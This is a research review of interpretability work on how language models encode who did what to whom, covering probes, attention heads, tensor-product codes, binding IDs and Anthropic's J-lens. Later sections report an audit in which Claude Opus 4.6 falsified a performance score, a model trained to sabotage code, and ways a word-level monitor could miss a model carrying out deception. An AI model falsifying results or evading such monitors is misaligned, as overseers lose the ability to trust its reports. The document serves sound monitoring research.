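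Working out who gave and who received is easier in ordinary text than it looks. Li, Lynch and van Schijndel (2025) note in *Decomposing Semantic Decomposition Reveals Origin of Thematic Roles in LLMs* that over 96% of the sentences in a standard English collection of such property labels are active, so a probe that treats the subject as the agent will rarely be wrong on them. Where the grammar is ambiguous, plausibility usually indicates the roles, since librarians are more likely to lend novels to students than the reverse.

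Li and colleagues added passive sentences to rebalance the data, trained GPT-2 medium and RoBERTa-large to predict agent and patient properties, and split each prediction into the contributions of individual words. In GPT-2, evidence for agent properties came disproportionately from the noun phrase, while the verb mattered more for patient properties. When the participants were police dogs, "police" counted as evidence that they had instigated the event and "dogs" as evidence against it. But noun phrases provided positive evidence of agenthood only where the grammar allowed it, as the subject of an active sentence or after "by" in a passive one. These models were therefore using both plausibility and grammar. To measure what grammar contributes by itself, researchers need reversible sentences, where plausibility doesn't help.

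### Which sentences count as similar

The most detailed study with such sentences is *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025). It covers four models trained only to predict text: BERT and GPT-2 small, with a little over 100 million parameters each, and Llama 2 and Persimmon, with 7 and 8 billion. Denning and colleagues left out models also trained on human feedback because they wanted to know whether predicting words is enough to learn roles.

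Their first experiment started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with four variants. To represent a whole sentence, they took the model's vector at the final full stop, or at BERT's special sentence token, which can collect information from every word. They then calculated how closely two such vectors $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

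A group of 117 people rated the similarity of pairs from a subset of the same material. The table shows how the variants compare with "The lawyer saved the author".

| Variant | Who saves whom | Similarity in all four models | Similarity for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | Highest | Low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Second | High |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Third | High |
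| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | Lowest | Low |

People sorted the sentences by who saved whom and gave little weight to wording. The models' vectors were closest for sentences with the same words, and among those, for the one with the same grammar. In each model, the vector for "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to the vector for "The author saved the lawyer" than to the one for "The author was saved by the lawyer." The pattern held across layers and also appeared in the two larger models.

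The vectors may still encode the roles. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, which in Llama 2 have 4,096 numbers each. If a model kept the roles in a few directions and used the rest for vocabulary, style and grammar, reversing the roles would barely change the overall similarity. Training a model to predict the next word may do little to make roles more prominent, because the text after "The lawyer saved the author" often depends more on topic and style than on who saved whom. People who rate the similarity of two sentences, by contrast, usually compare what the sentences report. The experiment shows that roles do not dominate these vectors, but finding out whether the vectors encode roles at all requires a different test.

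### Twelve ways to report a gift

For their second experiment, Denning and colleagues switched to giving. They wrote 50 sets of sentences, each reporting a gift in 12 constructions and in both directions, which makes 1,200 sentences. In the version where the man gives the woman milk, one set includes:

- The man gave the woman the milk.
- It was the milk that the man gave to the woman.
- The woman was given the milk by the man.
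- It was the woman who the man gave the milk to.

Denning and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell, from the difference between their vectors, whether two sentences from the same set had the same giver. They trained it on ten of the constructions and tested it on pairs from the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of holding out two constructions.

Many layers had accuracy above chance (0.5), but mostly below 0.6. The fifth layer of GPT-2 small did best, averaging between 0.59 and 0.67. Even there, accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions were new, and about 35% of the tests were at chance or worse. A general code for the giver should not depend so heavily on the construction.

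The classifier may be partly to blame, however. Suppose one direction in the vectors has the value $r = +1$ when the man gives and $r = -1$ when the woman gives. Subtracting one sentence's value from the other's yields

$$r_1 - r_2 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the giver is the same} \\ +2 \text{ or } -2 & \text{if the giver differs} \end{cases}$$

A linear classifier can draw only one boundary along this direction, so it cannot separate the zeros from values on both sides of them unless the sentences in each pair always come in a suitable order. A model could therefore represent the giver perfectly and still do badly on this test. Denning and colleagues also tried joining the two vectors end to end, but this does not solve the problem, and the results were similar or weaker. They acknowledge that the roles might be present in a form that a linear classifier misses. Researchers have since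 read roles from larger models almost perfectly, and *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) describes an internal readout that follows a doctor's role rather than the doctor's position in the sentence. The low scores do not show that language models in general fail to represent roles.

### An attention head that follows the agent

Denning and colleagues found much clearer evidence in BERT's attention heads. For each of the 144 heads, they recorded the attention weights in both directions between the verb, the item and the two people, except those between the verb and the item. A classifier then used the resulting ten numbers from each of two sentences to judge whether the giver was the same in both. Several heads did well, and the best, head 5 in layer 11, reached an accuracy of 0.79. Its accuracy hardly changed with the grammar, from 0.80 for the most similar constructions to 0.78 for the least similar.

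In this head, the verb and the item both attend more to the agent than to the recipient, and the recipient attends more to the agent than the agent does to the recipient. In "The man gave the woman the milk", attention from "gave", "milk" and "woman" thus converges on "man". In most of the constructions, this pattern held wherever the agent appeared in the sentence.

The score of 0.79 is above the human figure of 0.703, but the two measure different things. The volunteers weren't asked to identify the giver. They rated how similar sentences were, and 70.3% of them gave a higher rating to a pair with the same giver than to a pair with opposite givers. Someone who understood every sentence could still find two sentences quite similar when the giver and recipient were swapped. The human figure therefore roughly indicates how strongly roles affect people's judgements, but doesn't measure comprehension.

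Denning and colleagues designed the 12 constructions so that no single trick would work for all of them, but the rule about "by" and "from" works for 11. All five passive constructions name the giver after "by", and in six of the seven active ones the giver is the first person mentioned. The exception is "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". If a head followed this rule, a perfect classifier would judge 55 of the 66 pairs of constructions correctly, or 83%. This is close to the average of 0.79, so the average doesn't show whether a head finds the agent or follows the rule. The head's behaviour on the exception would be more informative.

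The analysis covers only BERT because the other three models cannot attend to later words. In "The milk was given to the woman by the man", the verb comes before both people. BERT can attend from "given" to "man", but GPT-2 cannot, so several of the ten numbers would be missing, and which ones would depend on the construction. The experiment does not show whether GPT-2's heads combine the same information at a later word.

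The two attention results suggest that a model might find the agent in steps, first linking each verb to its subject and then using "was" and "by" to work out whether the subject acts or is acted on. Lee and colleagues' subject head is in the third of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and Denning and colleagues' agent head is in the eleventh of BERT's 12. But the two heads come from different models, and nobody has shown that a subject head feeds an agent head in the same model. The role can be decoded from the agent head, but Denning and colleagues did not test whether BERT uses it, for example by removing the head to see whether BERT's predictions about the man and the woman changed.

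### What comes from pre-training

A role probe can also succeed because it learns the task itself, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed for parts of speech. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, approached this problem by training four small transformers from scratch on Wikipedia text, with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters excluding the embeddings (the table of starting vectors for each token). The models then answered questions about roles. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is the agent, and the answer to "Where did someone take a walk?" is the location. An added layer marked where the answer started and ended in the sentence, and F1 measured how much the marked phrase overlapped with the correct one.

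Griffiths and Musolesi compared three conditions. The transformer layers kept their random starting values in the untrained condition and the values learned from Wikipedia in the frozen condition. In both, the researchers trained only the embeddings and the answer layer on the role questions. In the fine-tuned condition, they trained the whole model on those questions. The last column of the table shows the advantage of frozen over untrained layers in a stricter version of the test.

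| Parameters without embeddings | Untrained F1 | Frozen F1 | Fine-tuned F1 | Advantage in the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | +0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | +2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | +3.6 |

Reading Wikipedia was worth 12 to 19 points, although nobody had told the models anything about roles. The share of the total improvement that came from pre-training was

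$$E = \frac{F_{\text{frozen}} - F_{\text{untrained}}}{F_{\text{fine-tuned}} - F_{\text{untrained}}}$$

It fell from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.47 in the two largest, because fine-tuning helped the larger models more.

Training could still change the embeddings in the frozen condition. An embedding cannot encode a role by itself, since "dog" has the same embedding in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". But adjusting the embeddings changes what enters the frozen layers, which can make those layers more useful for the task. Griffiths and Musolesi allowed this because the models had never seen the marker that separates the question from the sentence. In the stricter test, only that marker's embedding and the answer layer could change. The advantage shrank to 3.6 points in the largest model and disappeared in the two smallest. This test may be too strict, since everything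 the model learns about the new format has to pass through a single token. Still, the evidence that pre-training puts role information into the transformer layers themselves is much weaker than it appeared from the advantage of 12 to 19 points.

The questions are also easier than reversed pairs. A model can answer "Who took a walk?" without knowing the roles if the sentence mentions only one creature that can walk, and "where" narrows the answer to places. A better test would ask "Who bit someone?" about both "The dog bit the child" and "The child bit the dog", where the answers differ.

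Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for neurons that respond selectively to one role. They switched off the agent neurons in each pre-trained model, fine-tuned it on the role questions, and measured its F1 on questions about agents. The score fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models, but rose by 1.9 points in the next largest and 14.4 in the largest. They conclude that agent neurons matter in small models but interfere in larger ones. Neurons for time expressions, by contrast, helped with questions about time at every size.

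The evidence for interference is weak. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the scores are strangely low. The largest model's F1 on agents rose from about 10 to 24, although it scores 65.8 on the full set of questions. Griffiths and Musolesi attribute the low scores to the smaller number of questions per role, but fewer questions should make a score noisier, not lower. They also ran the test on GPT-2 and on Pythia, a family of open models, with five runs each and no retraining after switching off the neurons. In those tests, the effect shrank as model size increased but never clearly reversed. It went from −9.4 to −0.8 points in GPT-2, and from −8.3 through −1.5 to +0.5 in Pythia, with the last figure indistinguishable from zero. Switching off random neurons changed almost nothing.

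The results therefore show only that a few selected neurons matter less for agents as models within a family grow. Griffiths and Musolesi interpret this as a shift from concentrated to distributed representation. As further support, they count how many attention and feed-forward layers it takes to account for 80% of the total effect on agents. The count rises from about 2 of 4 layers in their smallest model to 21 of 48 in the larger GPT-2, but the share falls from 58% to 44%. The count therefore doesn't show that larger models spread the agent role over more neurons, though they may well do so.

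### The agent is not always the giver

These results don't show whether a model distinguishes the giver in a sale from the agent, the person who acts. In Denning and colleagues' sentences, the agent is always the giver, so their best head could be marking either role or both. PropBank's ARG0 label goes to the seller for "sell" and the buyer for "buy", so GPT-4o could label both sentences about Mary and Tom correctly without representing that Mary is the giver in each. A model could also answer questions such as "Who bought something?" without representing who gave.

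One property in Spaulding and colleagues' study concerns possession, but it describes the item rather than the people. Of the participants that GPT-4o described as changing possession, it labelled 79.2% as ARG1, the usual label for the thing sold or bought, and only 7.1% as ARG0. One would expect this of a model that handles transfers correctly, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o can identify who ends up with the item.

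A model might not need a separate code for the giver. It could combine the agent with the direction of transfer given by the verb, since things move away from the agent with "sell" and "lend" and towards the agent with "buy" and "steal". Running BERT's agent head on "Tom bought the bike from Mary" would be a simple first check. "Bought" should attend mostly to Tom if the head marks agents, or to Mary if it marks givers. An intervention could test the idea further by changing a model's internal signal so that Tom becomes the agent. If the model does combine the agent with the verb, this should make Tom the giver in a sentence with "sold" and the recipient in one with "bought".

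## Whether roles have a general code, and whether monitoring tools can read it

A model could represent Mary as the giver in "Mary sold Tom the bike" and Tom as the giver in "Tom sold Mary the bike" with internal states that have nothing in common. Neither state would then help the model represent Anna as the giver when she sells something. With a general code, being the giver would change a participant's vector in the same way whoever the participant is. The model could then handle names it has never seen in that role, and anyone monitoring it would only have to find the code once.

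### Why adding up concepts loses who did what

A model can't record who gives to whom just by adding together the vectors for the people and their roles, although addition is the simplest theory of how one vector holds several concepts. Suppose a model has two numbers per vector, with Mary as (1, 2), Tom as (3, 1), giver as (1, 0) and recipient as (0, 1). Adding all four gives (5, 4), whether Mary gives to Tom or Tom gives to Mary. Researchers call such a sum a bag of concepts.

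The model could instead have a separate vector for each combination, such as Mary-as-giver. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that a language has far too many combinations for this, and that unrelated vectors would not capture what the combinations share. They favour a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, the tensor product, which multiplies each participant (the "filler") by its role before adding. Each multiplication produces a small grid of numbers:

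$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Mary as giver}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Tom as recipient}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If Tom gives to Mary, the columns change places, so the two events no longer look the same. To find the giver, one multiplies the grid by the giver vector, which picks out the first column, (1, 2), and that is Mary. In general, for participants $f_i$ with roles $r_i$,

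$$E=\sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}, \qquad E\,u_j=f_j$$

where $u_j$ is a vector that gives 1 when multiplied by role $j$ and 0 when multiplied by any other role. Such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. The same $u_j$ works for every name, which is what makes the code general. A residual stream is a list of numbers and not a grid, but a model could write the grid out as a list and mix the numbers together. In effect, each role would then transform a name's vector in its own fixed way, and the model would add up the results.

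Zhang and McCoy tested whether real models do something like this. They generated 29,645 sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician" from 77 occupations and five verbs, then trained a small network to reproduce a model's vector for each sentence from tensor products of its subject, verb and object. For three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the network accounted for 64% to 74% of the variation in the vectors at the full stop. It accounted for 90% to 94% for three embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for uses such as search.

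They also checked whether the code generalises. In one version, the network never saw seven of the nouns as subjects or another seven as objects during training. It still accounted for about 95% of the variation on sentences with those combinations, compared with 97% on other new sentences. This is good evidence for a general code, but for sentences they ran this test only with the embedding models. Their sentences are all active, so the subject always comes first and is always the agent, and the code could represent grammatical position rather than event roles.

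### A general code that a probe can miss

Even a perfect tensor product can defeat an ordinary probe. Suppose researchers record the grid for one participant at a time and train a linear probe to tell givers from recipients. The following score works perfectly for Mary and Tom, with +1 when they give and −1 when they receive:

$$s = 0.2\,(E_{11}-E_{12}) + 0.4\,(E_{21}-E_{22})$$

A new person, Anna, has the vector (−2, −1). The probe's score is −0.8 when she gives and +0.8 when she receives, so it gets her role wrong every time. Yet multiplying her grid by the giver vector still returns Anna's vector, (−2, −1). This code makes it easy to work out who the giver is, whatever the name. Deciding whether a particular person is the giver is harder for a linear probe, because the answer depends on a name and a role multiplied together. Real vectors for people have a lot in common, so a real probe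 should do better on new names than this one. But poor transfer to new participants doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a general code.

### Looking for the words "agent" and "recipient"

Language models also have vectors for the words "agent" and "recipient", and these might double as general role codes. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for them with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer to see which words it is closest to. They used generated sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", each paired with a formal notation that here labels Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the theme, meaning the item. Just before each of some 6,500 names, they measured how close Llama-3's vector was to each role word. "Agent" almost always scored highest, but after they subtracted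 each role word's average score, the correct word scored highest for all three roles. Llama-2 did not show this pattern.

The result is suggestive because it didn't require a trained probe and about half the sentences are passive. However, the model has not yet read the name at that point. It has read something like "by" or "sold the cake to", which an agent or a recipient is likely to follow whatever the event, so cue words alone could explain the result. Wu and colleagues also didn't intervene on these vectors, because the beginning of a sentence usually allows only one role to come next.

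Another of their experiments is less open to this objection. They compared the vector for a whole sentence with the vectors for its formal notation and for the same notation with the two names swapped. The sentence's vector was closer to that of the correct notation, even when they shuffled the notation's parts to break any link with word order. Only BLOOM, an older multilingual model, did little better than chance. Roles therefore affect the overall direction of these vectors, though shared wording and grammar affected it more in Denning and colleagues' comparisons.

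### A lens for what a model might say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a tool for finding concepts that a model is using but has not written down. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It works in three steps:

1. Take the vector at some token in a middle layer, and calculate how a tiny change to each of its numbers would change the final-layer vectors at that token and at all later ones. This table of effects is a Jacobian.
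2. Average the table over many positions in a thousand varied texts, which removes effects that are specific to one text.
3. Multiply a new vector by the averaged table, and then apply the model's usual output step to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The averaged table for layer $\ell$ is

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t'\ge t$$

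The top-scoring words are the ones the vector would make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later, in an average context. The logit lens skips the first two steps and treats the middle layers as if they already used the final layer's coordinates, so it works less well in earlier layers.

The J-lens gives every word in the vocabulary a direction. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues call the vectors that can be built from a small number of them, usually at most 25, the J-space. They compare it to the brain's global workspace, which, according to one neuroscientific theory, makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. In Anthropic's Claude models, the J-space part of a concept's vector accounts for a median of only 6% to 7% of its variation, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. When they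 told a model to think of a sport and then name it, replacing the J-space part of "soccer" with that of "rugby" changed the answer. Across many categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, while swapping the rest of the vector did so only 5% of the time.

The J-lens takes little compute to run and produces words a person can read, which makes it attractive for monitoring. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score. "Manipulation" was active in its J-space as it typed the false values. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, "secretly" and "fraud" were active at the start of ordinary-looking answers.

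Gurnee and colleagues don't consider J-space monitoring sufficient, partly because well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, calls the J-lens a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. How well the J-lens works may also depend on the model. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

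The J-lens outputs a list of concepts without showing how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight". They leave open whether the J-space contains further structure that a list of words can't show.

### Testing the workspace for roles

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues later tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* on three open models. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-3-12B are base models, trained only to predict text, while Gemma-3-27B-IT also had training to follow instructions. The test sentences were about three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. One person in each pair was the target, and every set of four sentences put the target in both roles and both positions:

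- The doctor treated the lawyer.
- The lawyer was treated by the doctor.
- The doctor was treated by the lawyer.
- The lawyer treated the doctor.

This worked example has a lawyer in place of the nurse. The 2,400 sentences per model also included clefts ("It was the doctor who …"), relative clauses and datives, which describe giving something to someone. The roles in datives are giver and recipient, but the main scores combine datives with the other sentence types.

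After each sentence, the models completed an answer to a question such as "Who treated someone?" For the four sentences above, the log-odds of "doctor" against "lawyer" were +8.75, +8.37, −1.00 and −2.38, so the model favored the right person every time, though by a smaller margin when the doctor was the patient. Overall, role accuracy was 79% in Qwen, 88% in the smaller Gemma and 99% in the larger one.

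Dawlah and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the target's role from a layer about three quarters of the way through each model. They tested the full residual stream, its J-space part, the rest of the stream without that part, and a random subspace of the stream with as many dimensions as the J-space part has active words. The table shows accuracy at the end of the sentence. Chance is 0.5.

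| Model | Full residual stream | Everything except J-space | Random subspace | J-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.589 | 0.573 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.590 | 0.574 |

The models clearly hold information about who did what, and nearly all of it lies outside the J-space. More flexible probes did not change this, including one that could multiply pairs of numbers, as reading a role from a tensor product may require. The comparison with the random subspace is slightly unfair, because the random subspace yields the same 16 measurements for every sentence, while the active J-space words vary between sentences. But the gap between 0.98 and 0.58 is far too large for this to explain. The most active words in the larger Gemma included "sentence", "noun" and "Passive", so the J-space did carry some grammatical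 information, though not who acted on whom.

But the timing of the question may matter. These models process text from left to right, and the question came after the sentence, so the vectors that Dawlah and colleagues probed could not depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues found that a question can change what enters the J-space. The word "past" was not among the top words when Claude had to continue a passage set in the past, but it was when an earlier question had asked when the events took place. Assigning roles while reading may be the kind of automatic processing that bypasses the J-space until a task requires the result. If so, putting "Who treated someone?" before the sentence could make the role appear there.

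### From one pair of people to another

The scores of 0.975 to 0.989 don't show that the models have a general role code, because the training and test sentences were about the same pairs of people. A probe could have learned to recognise the doctor acting on the nurse, and separately the teacher acting on the student. It could also have relied on vectors for phrases such as "by the doctor", which would identify the agent in that pair but not in any other.

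Dawlah and colleagues therefore also trained probes on two pairs and tested them on the third. Accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 for the full residual stream, well below chance (0.5). They attribute this to the set-up of the test, since the J-space and everything outside it also scored below chance. The labels are a problem at this position because a probe trained on doctors and teachers cannot determine from the final vector whether the driver or the passenger is the target. Even a model with a perfect role code could therefore fail the test. This explains the lack of transfer, but not why the scores fell so far below chance.

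At the target's own token, it is clear which person the label refers to. There, probes on the full residual stream reached 0.594 in Qwen, 0.644 in the smaller Gemma and 0.601 in the larger one, against 0.510 to 0.524 for the J-space. These scores look poor next to 0.98, but perfect accuracy was out of reach. In half of the sentences, the target comes first, so its vector cannot yet reflect the verb or the role. A probe can only guess in such cases, so the highest possible score is about

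$$\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(1.0)=0.75$$

If the probes were at chance on the targets that came first, they were right about 69% to 79% of the time on the others. In Qwen, the probe on the random subspace scored 0.713, close to the ceiling and well above the probe on the full stream. The subspace contains no information that the full stream lacks, so the full-stream probe must have missed information that transfers to a new pair, probably because it relied on details of the two training pairs. The evidence for a general code is therefore stronger than it appears from the transfer scores. But it is still weak, because there were only three pairs of people and a different subspace did best in each model.

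### Steering and ablation

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by steering. For each person, they fitted a direction that made the model more or less likely to name that person as the agent. In the smaller Gemma, steering along this direction raised the log-odds of naming that person by 0.94, and steering the opposite way lowered them by 0.99. A random direction of the same strength changed them by −0.01.

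This could just mean that the push makes the model say "doctor" more often. To test for an effect on the role itself, they measured whether the push changed the gap between sentences where the doctor acts and sentences where the doctor is acted on. The effect was no larger than with a control direction for someone the sentence did not mention, such as a chef. An effect on roles should have produced a clearly positive score, but at the highest strength in the larger Gemma, the scores were −0.181 for the real direction and −0.216 for the control.

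This null result is weak evidence about whether the workspace represents roles. The fitting method finds a direction that makes the model answer "doctor" instead of the other person, averaged over sentences with the doctor in either role. Such a direction should favour "doctor" regardless of who acted, and it did. The push also changed the whole residual stream, not just the J-space.

A separate check of whether the edits were strong enough also failed. Swapping the J-space parts of "doctor" and "nurse" should have made the model more likely to name the other person, but it changed the probability by at most 0.0048, below the minimum of 0.05 that Dawlah and colleagues had set. They acknowledge that the edit may have been too weak. It covered one token in one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues made their successful sport swap at every token position.

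Removing the ten most active J-space directions at the target's token had a clearer effect. In the larger Gemma, it lowered role accuracy from 99% to 74%. It harmed answers about roles more than answers about which person matched a professional cue, and the difference was 27.5% of the role answers' normal margin. Removing random directions instead gave a difference of 0.6%. Removing J-space directions at the end of the sentence had no effect. Qwen showed almost no effect at either position.

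Dawlah and colleagues count this as an effect in one model of three, but the result for the smaller Gemma is better described as inconclusive. That model's role accuracy at the target's token fell from 88% to 74%, and the extra harm was 27.3%, nearly the same as in the larger model. They excluded this result because the two kinds of question were not equally difficult for the smaller model, and removing random directions also did considerable harm (10.1%). Even if the effect in the larger Gemma is real, the J-space may not hold the role, which probes could hardly read there. It might instead help identify the participant who has the role, so that removing the J-space breaks the link between role and participant.

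Dawlah and colleagues also found the effect in the larger Gemma with two other lenses, one of them a variant called the R-lens. In their introduction, they correctly say that the R-lens differs from the J-lens only in how it calculates directions, but they later contradict this by writing that it indexes directions by relation and shows which relational structures exist. Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda, who introduced the R-lens in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, changed only the backward pass, the step that traces effects from the final layer back to earlier ones, to reduce the build-up of errors. The output is still a ranked list of words. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the page for the released files, confirms that the model's own calculations are identical for both lenses. The agreement between the two lenses is a useful check on the calculation,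 but it doesn't show what a tool for reading relations would find.

### Why the probing results disagree

Denning and colleagues' classifiers could barely detect whether two sentences had the same giver, while Dawlah and colleagues' probes identified roles almost perfectly. The gap may be partly due to model size, since the largest model Denning and colleagues tested had 8 billion parameters. But the tasks were also very different.

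| Test | New constructions | New participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denning and colleagues, pairs of sentences | Yes | No | Mostly below 0.6, at best 0.67 |
| Dawlah and colleagues, same people | No | No | 0.975 to 0.989 |
| Dawlah and colleagues, new people, at the target's token | No | Yes | 0.594 to 0.644 |

Although Denning and colleagues did not test on new participants, they trained a single classifier for all 50 sets of nouns. This works best if swapping giver and recipient changes the vector in the same way for every pair of people. With a tensor product, it doesn't. The difference between the two versions of a sentence about a man and a woman is

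$$(f_{\text{man}}-f_{\text{woman}})\,(r_{\text{giver}}-r_{\text{recipient}})^{\top}$$

The second part is the same for everyone, but the first depends on who is involved. A lawyer and an author would produce a different direction from a doctor and a nurse, and a single classifier would have to handle 50 such directions at once. This is possible, since even GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per vector, but it is much harder than recognising the doctor's role in sentences about only the doctor and the nurse. Both studies therefore got low scores when a probe had to treat different participants alike.

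The other problem is the use of differences between vectors. For any two new constructions, each set of nouns provided four test pairs, and a perfect role code would put two of them at 0 (same giver), one at +2 and one at −2 (opposite givers). A boundary at 1 would sort three of the four correctly. But Denning and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which wouldn't find even this boundary if the training pairs were balanced in the same way. Any weight on the role direction would then fit the data as well as the opposite weight. For such a classifier, the average of two equally good solutions is at least as good as either, and here the average weight is zero. The classifier would therefore give the role direction no weight and score at chance, however clearly the model represented the giver.

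A fixed order would solve this. If the sentence in which the man is the giver always came first, all pairs with opposite givers would be at +2, but Denning and colleagues don't mention a fixed order. A simpler solution is to probe one sentence at a time for whether the man is the giver, which is close to what Dawlah and colleagues did.

The weak results in the earlier study are thus compatible with the strong ones in the later study, and both are compatible with a general code, but they don't establish one. That would take a test with many more people, in which both the participants and the constructions are new, and a readout that identifies the giver instead of sorting people into givers and others. The test should also include verbs like "buy", so that the giver is not always the agent.

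### Who is deceiving whom

Dawlah and colleagues chose their topic because anyone monitoring an AI system needs to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". The first calls for intervention, while the second describes an attempted trick that the model may be handling well. A J-lens readout could contain "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" in both cases.

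Anthropic's own examples show how this could happen. "Fake" was active when Claude read search results that someone had rigged to manipulate it, when it read a staged scenario meant to test it, and when the model trained to sabotage code began an answer. The word indicates that deception is involved, but not who is responsible. A monitor that raised an alarm at every "fake" would flag a model for noticing an attack. If its operators adjusted it to ignore such cases, it could also miss a model that was carrying out an attack.

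Context often shows who is doing what to whom. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, "manipulation" was active while the model was typing false values, so there was little doubt that the model was doing the manipulating. It is harder to tell when the transcript looks innocent and the internal state is the only evidence, and monitoring tools of this kind exist largely for such cases. Dawlah and colleagues did not test realistic transcripts or sentences about deception, and they leave open how often the problem would arise in practice.

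A monitor for transactions would have the same limitation. If a model is about to transfer money between a customer and the company the model works for, the concepts "customer", "company" and "pay" would be active whichever party was about to lose the money. The probe results suggest that the missing information is available in the rest of the residual stream, so a monitor could look there instead. For example, it could use propositional probes, which are designed to read whole statements rather than single concepts. Such a probe has to recover which participant has which role, so it depends on how the model links participants to roles.

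## How a thing is tied to its holder

Suppose a text reads "Mary has the bike. Tom has the lamp." To tell who has the lamp, a model has to bind each item to its holder. It can't rely on training for this link, because the training text may never have mentioned this Mary or this bike, so it has to create the link in its activations as it reads. Texts like this are the easiest place to study what the link consists of, because no item changes holder. Most of the experiments use boxes and their contents, or people and their home countries, instead of owners and property.

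### A tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use binding IDs, internal tags that mark which things go together. Their texts placed two people in the capitals of different countries, as in "Alice lives in the capital city of France", and then asked which city one of them lives in. For Mary and Tom, their account would go like this:

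1. While reading, the model gives the first pair one ID and the second pair another, whatever the names and things are.
2. It adds a vector for the ID to the holder's vector, and a partner vector to the item's.
3. When a question names a holder, the model finds the item with the matching ID and answers with it.

For pair number $k$, the vectors are

$$\text{holder}_k = f(\text{name}) + b_{\text{holder}}(k), \qquad \text{item}_k = g(\text{thing}) + b_{\text{item}}(k)$$

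The two ID vectors in a pair can differ, as long as the model can match them to each other. Adding vectors loses who did what when a single sum represents a whole event, but here each name and each thing has its own token and so its own vector.

For example, in a toy model with three numbers per vector, the first two identify the person or thing, and the third holds the ID.

| Token | Person or thing | ID | Sum |
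|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |
| bike | (2, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 5, 2) |
| Tom | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (3, 1, −1) |
| lamp | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | (4, 3, −2) |

If the model tests for a match by multiplying the third numbers, Tom and the lamp score (−1) × (−2) = 2, while Tom and the bike score (−1) × 2 = −2. The model would then answer that Tom has the lamp.

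We can swap the items' IDs using the difference between them, (0, 0, −4). Adding it to the bike's vector gives (2, 5, −2), and subtracting it from the lamp's gives (4, 3, 2). The vectors still identify a bike and a lamp, but Tom now matches the bike, so the model should give the wrong answer. Swapping the holders' IDs as well turns Mary's vector into (1, 2, −1) and Tom's into (3, 1, 1). Tom then matches the lamp again, so the two swaps should cancel out.

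### Making the model answer with the wrong pairing

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which numbers hold the ID. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs by subtracting the vectors of countries in first place from those of countries in second place, averaged over 500 samples. This cancelled out the particular countries and left mostly the difference in ID. They did the same for the people, then made the swaps in LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that the text supports.

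| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

The last row matters most because an intervention that merely damaged the model would also lower accuracy, but damaging the model a second time would not restore it. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, with accuracy staying at 97% or higher.

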